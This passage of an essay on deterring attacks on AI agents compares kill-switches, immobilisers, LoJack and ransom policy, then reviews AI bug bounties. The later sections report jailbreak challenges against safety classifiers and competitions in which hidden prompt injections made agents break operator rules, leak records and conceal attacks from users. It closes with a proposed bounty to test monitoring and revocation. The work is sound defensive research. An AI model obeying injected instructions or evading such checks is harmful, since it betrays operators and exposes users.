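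Part of that change could be displacement. Sullivan, in *Samsung phone thefts soar 51 percent (and Apple's 'kill-switch' is blamed)*, found the 51 per cent rise in the campaign's own report, which had given it much less attention than the fall in iPhone thefts. In San Francisco, robberies of Samsung phones rose by 12 per cent, but Elmer-DeWitt (2014) points out that thieves there overwhelmingly preferred iPhones. If, for illustration, they had been stealing five iPhones for every Samsung, then for every 100 iPhones they used to steal, they would now steal 38 fewer iPhones and two or three more Samsungs.

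National crime figures are also consistent with the lock having worked. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) report in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a British Home Office study, that theft from the person in England and Wales rose by 7 per cent in the year before the update and fell by 24 per cent in the year after. Most other kinds of crime did not follow this pattern. The researchers attribute the speed of the effect to how quickly the update spread, reaching almost 80 per cent of iPhones within three months.

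The number of phones with the lock therefore seems to have mattered most. Apple made the lock the default only in autumn 2014, so a given iPhone might not have had it on, but thieves knew they might steal one they couldn't resell. Publicity probably helped thieves and their buyers learn this sooner, though they would have found out anyway from the first few phones that didn't work. None of the figures separates the effect of the announcement from the effect of the lock itself.

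### How London's thieves adapted

The early success did not last in London. Police there received more than 100,000 reports of stolen smartphones in 2013. Android Authority gives a police figure of 117,211 phone thefts for 2024, about nine years after locks became standard on new iPhones and Android phones. The two counts may not cover exactly the same offences, and a police press release gives a 2024 total of 81,365. By either 2024 figure, phone theft was still common even though thieves could expect almost every phone to have a lock.

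Thieves can still sell a locked phone's screen and other parts, and gangs export phones in bulk. The Metropolitan Police's *Met cuts phone theft by 10,000 offences following year-long crackdown* describes an operation in which officers recovered more than 1,000 phones that a gang planned to send abroad. The gang had paid children as young as 14 up to hundreds of pounds to steal them. London's police commissioner, Mark Rowley, asked manufacturers to do more to stop criminals resetting, reusing and reselling stolen phones, which suggests that the locks don't always work.

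Some thieves snatch a phone while its owner is using it. iDrop News' *London Smartphone Theft Continues to Spiral Out of Control* notes that an unlocked phone gives them a much better chance of reaching banking and cryptocurrency accounts. These thefts most closely resemble the hijacking of an AI agent, because the thief has live access for a few minutes and locking the phone afterwards doesn't bring back money already moved.

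London's phone thefts have since fallen. The police recorded 71,391 in 2025, about 12 per cent fewer than in 2024. Telecompaper's *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London* reports 39,793 thefts and robberies for January to August 2026, down 19 per cent from the same months of 2025.

Several things changed at once. Police told CBS News (*London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers*) that a dedicated task force had reduced snatching from bikes and mopeds. They also broke up a gang behind 40 per cent of the offences, according to Tahir's *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* (2026). The police give much of the credit for an 18 per cent fall in iPhone thefts to an agreement with Apple to share data, including on whether stolen phones reconnect to mobile networks (*Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft*, The News International,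 2026). They may be right, but thefts of all phones fell by about as much, so the iPhone figure alone doesn't show that the agreement had any effect beyond that of the arrests.

### Immobilisers that thieves learned to expect

An engine immobiliser prevents hot-wiring by stopping a car from starting without its key. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this rule to measure the device's effect on theft in the Netherlands. They compared theft rates from 1995 to 2008 for 24 car models that each got the device as standard between 1995 and 1998, adjusting for model, car age and calendar year. The rule applied to cars based on when they were built, regardless of how worried their owners were about theft, so careful owners are unlikely to explain the result.

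Van Ours and Vollaard report that cars with an immobiliser had a 72 per cent lower risk of theft than cars without one. They estimate that the risk for older, unprotected cars rose by 26 per cent, though this figure is imprecise, and that the net reduction was 46 per cent. These percentages are differences in logarithms, which exaggerate large falls. The exact conversions are a risk about 51 per cent lower for protected cars than for unprotected ones, a 30 per cent rise for older cars and a net reduction of 37 per cent.

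Dutch thieves could not see from the street whether a car had an immobiliser, but they could make a good guess from its number plate, which showed roughly how old it was, and for some cars from the model. The Peugeot 205, for example, never had an immobiliser as standard, and Peugeot replaced it with the 206 in 1998. Thieves may have moved to older cars because they could guess which ones lacked immobilisers.

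The device worked best on cheap cars, which tended to attract joyriders and people who wanted a ride home after a night out. For executive cars, the estimated effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Professional thieves could steal the keys or haul the car away on a truck, and after about ten years some learned to reprogram the car's electronics. Announcing a response to hijacking might likewise deter a company's casual attackers but not those who resemble the Binance thieves.

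Morgan and colleagues found that vehicle thefts in seven countries fell by 34 to 46 per cent in the five years after immobilisers reached half of all vehicles. Immobilisers did not cause all of this fall, since thefts in England and Wales had already fallen by a third in the five years before. Displacement can also cancel the benefit for a time, as in Australia, where thefts kept rising until 2001 while thieves still had plenty of unprotected cars to choose from.

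Publicity seems to have played little part in how immobilisers deterred car theft. Most drivers don't know their car has one, and the police didn't catch a noticeably larger share of thieves. Immobilisers deterred thieves because they nearly always worked and because most cars had one within a decade or so.

### Trackers that thieves couldn't see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on and follow the signal. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) explains that the car carries no sticker because the company sells recovery, and a thief who knows about the tracker may make the car harder to recover.

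Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied the arrival of LoJack, a hidden car tracker, in American cities in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). Car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles after LoJack became available. According to the summary in NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), they estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. Thieves can't tell which cars have a LoJack, so it protects a neighbour's car as much as the buyer's. Buyers got less than a tenth of the total benefit, which gave them too little reason to buy.

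Typically, fewer than 2 per cent of cars had LoJack trackers five years after the system became available in an area. That could still matter to a thief who steals 100 cars a year, who would have an 87 per cent chance of taking at least one with a tracker. The police made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had LoJack, and in Los Angeles the signals led them to 53 "chop shops", where criminals take cars apart to sell the parts.

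Morgan and colleagues doubt that LoJack started the national fall in car theft. In four of the ten states they examined, thefts had peaked before LoJack arrived, and in New York thefts had already been falling for three years. Boston's record is more consistent with a LoJack effect, since car theft there began to fall in 1986, the year LoJack appeared, while violent crime kept rising. LoJack probably prevented many thefts, but the falls in the three cities also reflect whatever else was changing.

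### The trackers that Ford announced

From 2001, Ford installed LoJack free in selected new models in four Mexican states, and its dealers ran a long campaign publicizing which models had it. The transmitter was still hidden, but thieves could now know which cars to avoid.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' theft records from 1999 to 2004 to compare each group of cars before and after the programme began. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48 per cent, or about 119 fewer thefts a year. The records include stolen cars that the police later recovered, so the fall means that thieves took fewer of these cars.

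Some thefts moved to states without LoJack, where thefts of the same Ford models rose by 52 per cent, and by 156 per cent in the nearest of those states. Thieves had rarely stolen these models there before, so the rise came to only about 22 cars a year, or 18 per cent of the thefts that the programme prevented. Thefts of other models showed no clear increase. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks this is because many thieves were supplying a market in parts for particular models.

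The 18 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. In the 2008 version of the study, which grouped the cars differently and used a different statistical model, Gonzalez-Navarro concluded that thefts in neighbouring states had replaced most of the thefts that were prevented.

Ford's publicised programme of installing hidden trackers in cars is the best evidence from any of these fields that an announcement itself can deter. Thieves could not see the transmitters, so they had to rely on the publicity or on what had happened to other thieves, and thefts fell sharply as soon as the programme started. Thefts were 51 per cent lower in the first year and 44 per cent lower in the second, although only 60 per cent of owners paid the fee of about $100 a year to keep the service after the first year. The announcement apparently went on protecting cars whose trackers no longer worked, but Gonzalez-Navarro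 notes that thieves may not have known about the lapsed subscriptions. Ford always publicised the trackers it installed, so it is unclear from the study how much a silent programme would have reduced theft.

### Whether an agent's defence should be visible

A single company has good reason to copy Ford. If it announces that its invoice agent has a strong defence, it keeps most of the benefit, and some of the attackers it discourages will try other companies. The harm to others could be greater than in Mexico, because a thief who wants money can take it from any company's agent, while a dealer in stolen Ford parts needs a Ford.

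A firm that sells invoice agents to 10,000 businesses might prefer the American approach. It could hide tracking measures, such as decoy payment tokens, in some customers' systems and announce that it has done so without naming the customers. Attackers would then have to consider that any of the 10,000 businesses might have them. Publishing the odds of a check but not the location of the next one works the same way.

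However, low coverage is unlikely to be enough to deter attacks on agents. LoJack could deter thieves at 2 per cent coverage because one tracked car might send a thief to prison. In the earlier example, if nobody can identify the attacker, a 2 per cent chance that a hidden defence will stop him lowers his expected profit only from $95,000 to about $93,000. Denial alone would discourage him only if the defence were nearly as common and reliable as an immobiliser.

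Van Ours and Vollaard point out that making one defence universal invites offenders to concentrate on getting past it. Car thieves needed about ten years to succeed, but attackers can test software far more quickly, and a method that works on one agent may work on every copy.

### Refusing to pay kidnappers

A government that refuses to pay ransoms is also trying to make a crime unprofitable. The United States adopted its policy after the Palestinian group Black September murdered two American diplomats in Sudan in 1973. The policy has never stopped kidnappings altogether. In the years after 2001, kidnappers took 84 Americans, more than from any other country.

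Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether paying encourages more kidnapping. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows for sudden changes in the rate of kidnapping. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26 to 57 per cent. Sandler thinks many more Americans would have been kidnapped if their government had paid.

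Brian Jenkins of the research organisation RAND is much more sceptical about the policy. In a 2014 speech reported by The Times of Israel, he called the evidence that refusing concessions deters kidnappers "meager and unconvincing". RAND reached the same conclusion in its own review, noting that kidnappers most often made their demands of foreign governments, so an American refusal might not have mattered much to them. Jenkins still sees sound reasons to refuse, but thinks destroying the groups responsible reduces kidnapping more effectively.

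These findings conflict less than they seem to. Brandt and colleagues measured what happens after kidnappers get what they want, while RAND studied whether a declared refusal keeps them from trying. Paying could encourage kidnapping even if announcing a refusal does little to prevent it. Both kinds of study are observational, so their results may also reflect differences between countries that pay and countries that refuse in where their citizens travel and which groups operate there.

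Whether a refusal to pay deters kidnappers also depends on their motives. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that governments should pay, partly because most terrorist kidnappers start with political demands and ask for money only as a "Plan B". The Islamic State held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before it demanded any ransom. A refusal to pay does little to discourage a group that wants publicity, just as limiting an invoice agent's payments does little to discourage a saboteur.

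### Secret payments

A public refusal to pay ransom is a weaker deterrent if victims can pay in private. According to Boston University's *POV*, the United States and Britain refuse to pay, while France and Spain have implicitly acknowledged helping to arrange payments. Clendenin calls the American policy "toothless" as long as American companies meet kidnappers' demands with their insurers' support.

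Secrecy hides a payment from voters and researchers, but the kidnapper knows about it and can tell others. Potential kidnappers may therefore be the first to learn that an announced refusal to pay is false. Secret payments also make the evidence harder to interpret, because researchers may count a country as refusing when its companies regularly pay.

Ransom crime can be profitable even if few victims pay. If each attack costs a criminal $5,000 and the ransom is $100,000, he breaks even when one victim in 20 pays. Refusal alone would deter him only if more than 95 per cent of victims refused and he believed they would. An announced policy of refusal therefore helps only if it leads more victims to refuse or persuades criminals that more will.

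### Bans on ransomware payments

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands money to unlock them. In July 2025 the British government said it would ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies. Other victims would have to notify the government before paying. North Carolina and Florida had already banned payments by state and local government bodies. No one seems to have convincingly measured whether such bans reduce attacks.

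A legal ban should be more believable than a promise, because it takes the decision away from a manager whose systems are down. But these bans cover only some organizations, and criminals can easily tell a hospital from a private company. The Mexican results suggest that some would switch to victims who are still allowed to pay. Others would not notice the ban, because they attack whoever opens an infected email, and some would threaten to sell or publish stolen data instead. Britain's notification rule could make secret payments riskier, but it might also lead some victims to hide the attack itself.

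The company with the invoice agent could announce that it will never pay an extortionist who threatens to keep the agent offline. Like the threat of a shutdown, this promise would be more believable if clerks could pay urgent invoices by hand. If the company paid even once, the extortionist could demand more money or sell the company's name to someone else.

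## Bug bounties as a test of announced defences

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems and follow its published rules. A company may offer one even if it refuses to pay extortionists. If an operator has announced how it responds to hijacking, a bounty could show whether the response works before a thief attacks. But the AI bounty programmes of 2025 and 2026 mostly paid people to get past a safeguard rather than to test what they could do afterwards.

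### From scope to disclosure

Anthropic runs a fairly typical bounty for flaws in its infrastructure and code through HackerOne, which handles such programmes for many organisations. Under its May 2026 rules, the programme doesn't pay for denial-of-service attacks, attempts to trick employees, or jailbreaks, among other things. Most of these exclusions make sense, since no company wants hundreds of strangers sending malware to its staff. But they would rule out much of what the Binance thieves did, such as the fake job interview.

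The rules also offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. In return, researchers must attack only their own accounts, go no further than needed to prove a flaw exists, and keep none of the data they find. Anyone who demands money before revealing a flaw loses this protection.

A researcher who finds a flaw sends Anthropic a report with enough detail to reproduce it. The company acknowledges the report within three business days, then checks whether the flaw is real and decides what to do. It pays only the first person to report each flaw. Researchers may publish their findings, but they have to agree the timing with Anthropic so that it can fix the flaw first.

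### Finding flaws

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) says that bounties help companies find bugs they would have missed and give hackers a reason to report bugs instead of exploiting them. A bounty might also deter attackers by showing them that many people have already tried to break a defence. Of these three effects, finding bugs has the best evidence.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. A programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bug discoveries. Within one programme, however, a researcher's chance of finding each further bug fell faster than the rewards rose, so the expected payoff at the tenth bug was about a third of the payoff at the first. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each person's particular skills and habits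 of mind lead them to find some bugs and miss others.

Researchers therefore did better by moving between programmes. When a new one opened, the number of reports each existing programme received that month fell by slightly more than one, on average. Discoveries also slowed as a programme aged, to about a quarter of the first week's rate by week 32.

This makes a drop in bounty reports hard to interpret. The company may have fixed most of the flaws, or the researchers may have left for a newer programme. Inviting new researchers is one way to find out. The study can't show exactly how much they would add, because it relied on records of rewards, which contain little information about people who searched and found nothing, and because programmes with many easy flaws may attract more researchers.

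Finding a flaw does little good until someone fixes it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find and disclose 5,087 flaws in open-source software, but it knew of patches for only 629 of them. These flaws did not come from a bounty, but a successful bounty could create a similar backlog.

### Drawing people away from crime

There is much less evidence that bounties keep skilled people out of crime. Maillart and colleagues recommend making payment more predictable so that researchers have less reason to sell flaws on the black market, but they didn't measure how many sell there.

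In theory, a bounty works like any other alternative to attacking. The thief in the earlier example expected to profit from robbing the invoice agent unless he put the chance of a response above about 88 per cent. If reporting the weakness would leave him with $25,000 after his costs, he would do better to report it once he put that chance above about 65 per cent. A bounty and a believable response therefore strengthen each other. The sum is realistic for a serious flaw. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. But a thief might rob the agent first and claim the bounty later if he thought nobody would connect the two.

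Some attackers can't accept the offer, because Anthropic's rules exclude anyone living in a country under US sanctions, such as North Korea. The Binance thieves would probably not care much about $25,000. Bounties seem more likely to influence people who could earn a legal living from security work but haven't decided to. These people are hard to count, because someone who reports a flaw has no reason to admit having considered selling it.

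### Showing that a defence has survived

A large bounty could also make an announced defence more believable. If a company offers $10,000 for every way around its response and there are 100 ways, it may have to pay $1 million. A company with a strong defence can make the same offer cheaply. The offer is less convincing if the company can cap the total or reject reports as it pleases.

Maillart and colleagues did not study what criminals infer from a bounty, and neither did the AI programmes described below. The launch of Claude Fable 5 suggests that a bounty's results may not discourage some attackers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Within three days, the White House knew about the Amazon researchers' workaround. Anthropic's statement was still true because the workaround was narrow, but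 an attacker who needs help with only one task has little reason to be discouraged by the absence of a universal jailbreak. The researchers had no punishment to fear, so the episode did not test deterrence.

### The AI programmes of 2025 and 2026

Some of these programmes tested the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a private bounty and a public challenge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of stronger versions that use less compute. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives figures for the Fable 5 bounty.

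Other competitions tested whether people could hijack or misuse agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on the largest, a public competition in March and April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to prompt injection.

| Programme | Effort | Result |
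|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private classifier bounty | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid to four winners |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Almost 2,000 people, 1.8 million attempts on 22 models | Over 62,000 successful attacks |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 people, 272,000 attempts on 13 models | 8,648 successful attacks |
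| Cunningham and colleagues' final system | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5's public bounty | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none universal |

The classifier results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence than one might expect from so many attempts. Cunningham and colleagues counted a flaw as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Testers found 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts on the older system and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. Even if the new system were no better than the old, testers would have about a 12 per cent chance of finding at most one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts.

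A bounty also shows only what its entrants can do. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for one of Cunningham and colleagues' intermediate systems, but experts outside the programme found several, using automated tools and a lot of work. Something similar happened with Fable 5. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke single exchanges within hours and extended the method to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak.

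### Competitions to hijack agents

The two agent competitions resemble hijacking more closely. In the 2025 competition, participants tried to make agents break their operators' rules in 44 simulated jobs, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They succeeded against every model. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct conversation with the agent.

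Dziemian and colleagues made the task harder by requiring most attacks to leave no sign of trouble in the agent's final message to its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5 per cent rate is dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat, because someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

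Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, without the slowdown that Maillart and colleagues found in ordinary bounties. This may be partly because the organisers removed only exact copies of earlier attacks, so participants could keep scoring with variations on one attack. Participants also knew which action they had to cause and could read the agent's earlier conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. Newer models also seem more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (September 2026) describes the underlying model as the company's most robust yet against hidden instructions in an outside test.

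### Whether anyone tested the response

None of the programmes in the table seems to have tested what happens after a successful attack. In the agent competitions, the attacker won once the agent took a forbidden action. Nobody then revoked the agent's access or measured how much more the attacker could have taken. The rule about hiding attacks tested only whether a user would notice something wrong in the agent's last message, but an operator can also detect an attack by monitoring what the agent does.

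Anthropic acknowledged this gap in its 2025 challenge. It left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could keep working on the same target. It said that in normal use it could update its defences and investigate people who repeatedly set off the classifiers. Participants got past all eight questions only on the sixth and seventh days, so a quick response might have stopped some of them.

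If an operator allowed the attacker with the 0.5 per cent success rate only 20 attempts before cutting him off, his chance of succeeding would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. He might get around this by sending each attempt under a new name, and a bounty on the response could test whether that works.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March, comes close to testing an announced defence (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hijacking OpenAI's agents and evading account restrictions, suspensions and bans. OpenAI is therefore inviting people to defeat one form of revocation, though the programme doesn't specifically list using a hijacked agent's access after a shutdown. General jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as biological weapons.

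A hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify for OpenAI's programme. This spares staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could still succeed if repeated. An injection that works one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of working at least once if sent in ten emails.

### The dispute over reporting jailbreaks

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that people who find jailbreaks often have nowhere safe to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but only from approved researchers who sign non-disclosure agreements. The companies judge the reports by criteria that researchers can't see.

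A confidentiality agreement can keep a dangerous method away from criminals while the company fixes the weakness. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that these agreements have no end date and may prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. The agreements also leave the public to rely on the developer's own account of how its defences performed, which makes a bounty less useful as a signal to anyone, including attackers.

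Google has answered calls for a jailbreak programme by saying that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples, and that the buttons give researchers no way to describe a method. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

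Anthropic had already addressed some of these objections for cyberattacks. Its HackerOne programme for Fable 5, which opened after the June suspension, accepts jailbreak reports from anyone and doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing, and can tell other developers about the jailbreak. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, so people who might sell a jailbreak have no financial reason to report it.

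Anthropic still decides which findings matter. SecurityWeek's Eduard Kovacs reports that the company examined one researcher's claim and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. That may be correct, but outsiders can't check the usage records Anthropic relied on. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* makes a rival claim about the same model, but 0DIN runs its own bounty for AI flaws, so it has an interest in showing that there are many.

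The independent grading organisation that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would also warn every affected developer and pay rewards from a shared fund. They compare it to a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so it might benefit from more outside testing. Even so, an attacker has little reason to believe a company that runs and grades its own test.

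### Paying people to defeat the response

The company with the invoice agent could run a bounty on its response policy. It would build a copy of the agent with invented suppliers and a simulated bank, and connect it to the same kind of monitoring and revocation tools that protect the real one. Most testers would start with a working payment token or control of the agent, because the bounty would test what attackers can do after they gain access.

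| What the company pays for | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Stealing more than a set sum without causing a response | Thefts that the trigger misses |
| Using a token after the company has cancelled it | Slow revocation |
| Getting back in through another login or another copy of the agent | Access that revocation misses |
| Stopping the agent by sending only an email | A false shutdown that a saboteur could cause cheaply |

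Testers who try to cause a false shutdown should start with no access, as a real saboteur would. The company also needs to use the copy for this part of the test, because a successful attack on the live system would leave real suppliers unpaid. Ordinary bounties usually avoid this problem by excluding denial-of-service attacks, as Anthropic's does, so they are unlikely to reveal this weakness.

Staff who respond to alarms should not know which ones come from testers. Anthropic's security bounty asks researchers to label their requests with their HackerOne names, which helps the company tell research from crime. In a test of the response, someone outside the monitoring team could keep the list of names and step in only if staff were about to call the police. The company would have to limit the number of tests, or staff might assume that real alarms were tests.

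Testers would also learn about the defence, and some might misuse what they learned. The company could give the copy a different payment threshold from the real agent and change it for each tester. Its detection methods are harder to disguise, and protecting them is a better reason for a non-disclosure agreement than protecting the company's reputation. The agreement could cover those methods but let testers publish how many of them succeeded and how quickly the company responded.

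Results like these would help the company estimate two numbers in the attacker's calculation, the true chance of a response and how much he can take before it comes. In the earlier example, the company needed to stop more than about 88 per cent of attacks to make them unprofitable. If it stopped 24 independent attempts in a row, it could be about 95 per cent confident that it met that standard against attackers of similar skill. If an attacker loses nothing when the company responds, the standard rises to about 97 per cent, and the company would need to stop roughly 100 in a row for the same confidence.

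The bounty would not show whether anyone had been deterred, because it pays people to attack. A larger reward should increase the number of attempts, which a successful deterrent should reduce. The testers would also have agreed to attack their target and would face no punishment, like the professionals in the Tularosa study.

Publishing the results might still discourage thieves. Researchers could test this by adding a sixth notice to the proposed experiment with decoy agents. The notice would describe the automatic response and state how many paid testers had tried to defeat it and how many had failed. The researchers would first have to run the bounty on the decoys' defences so that these figures were true. If agents with this notice attracted fewer attacks than agents whose notice only described the response, the bounty would have added to deterrence.
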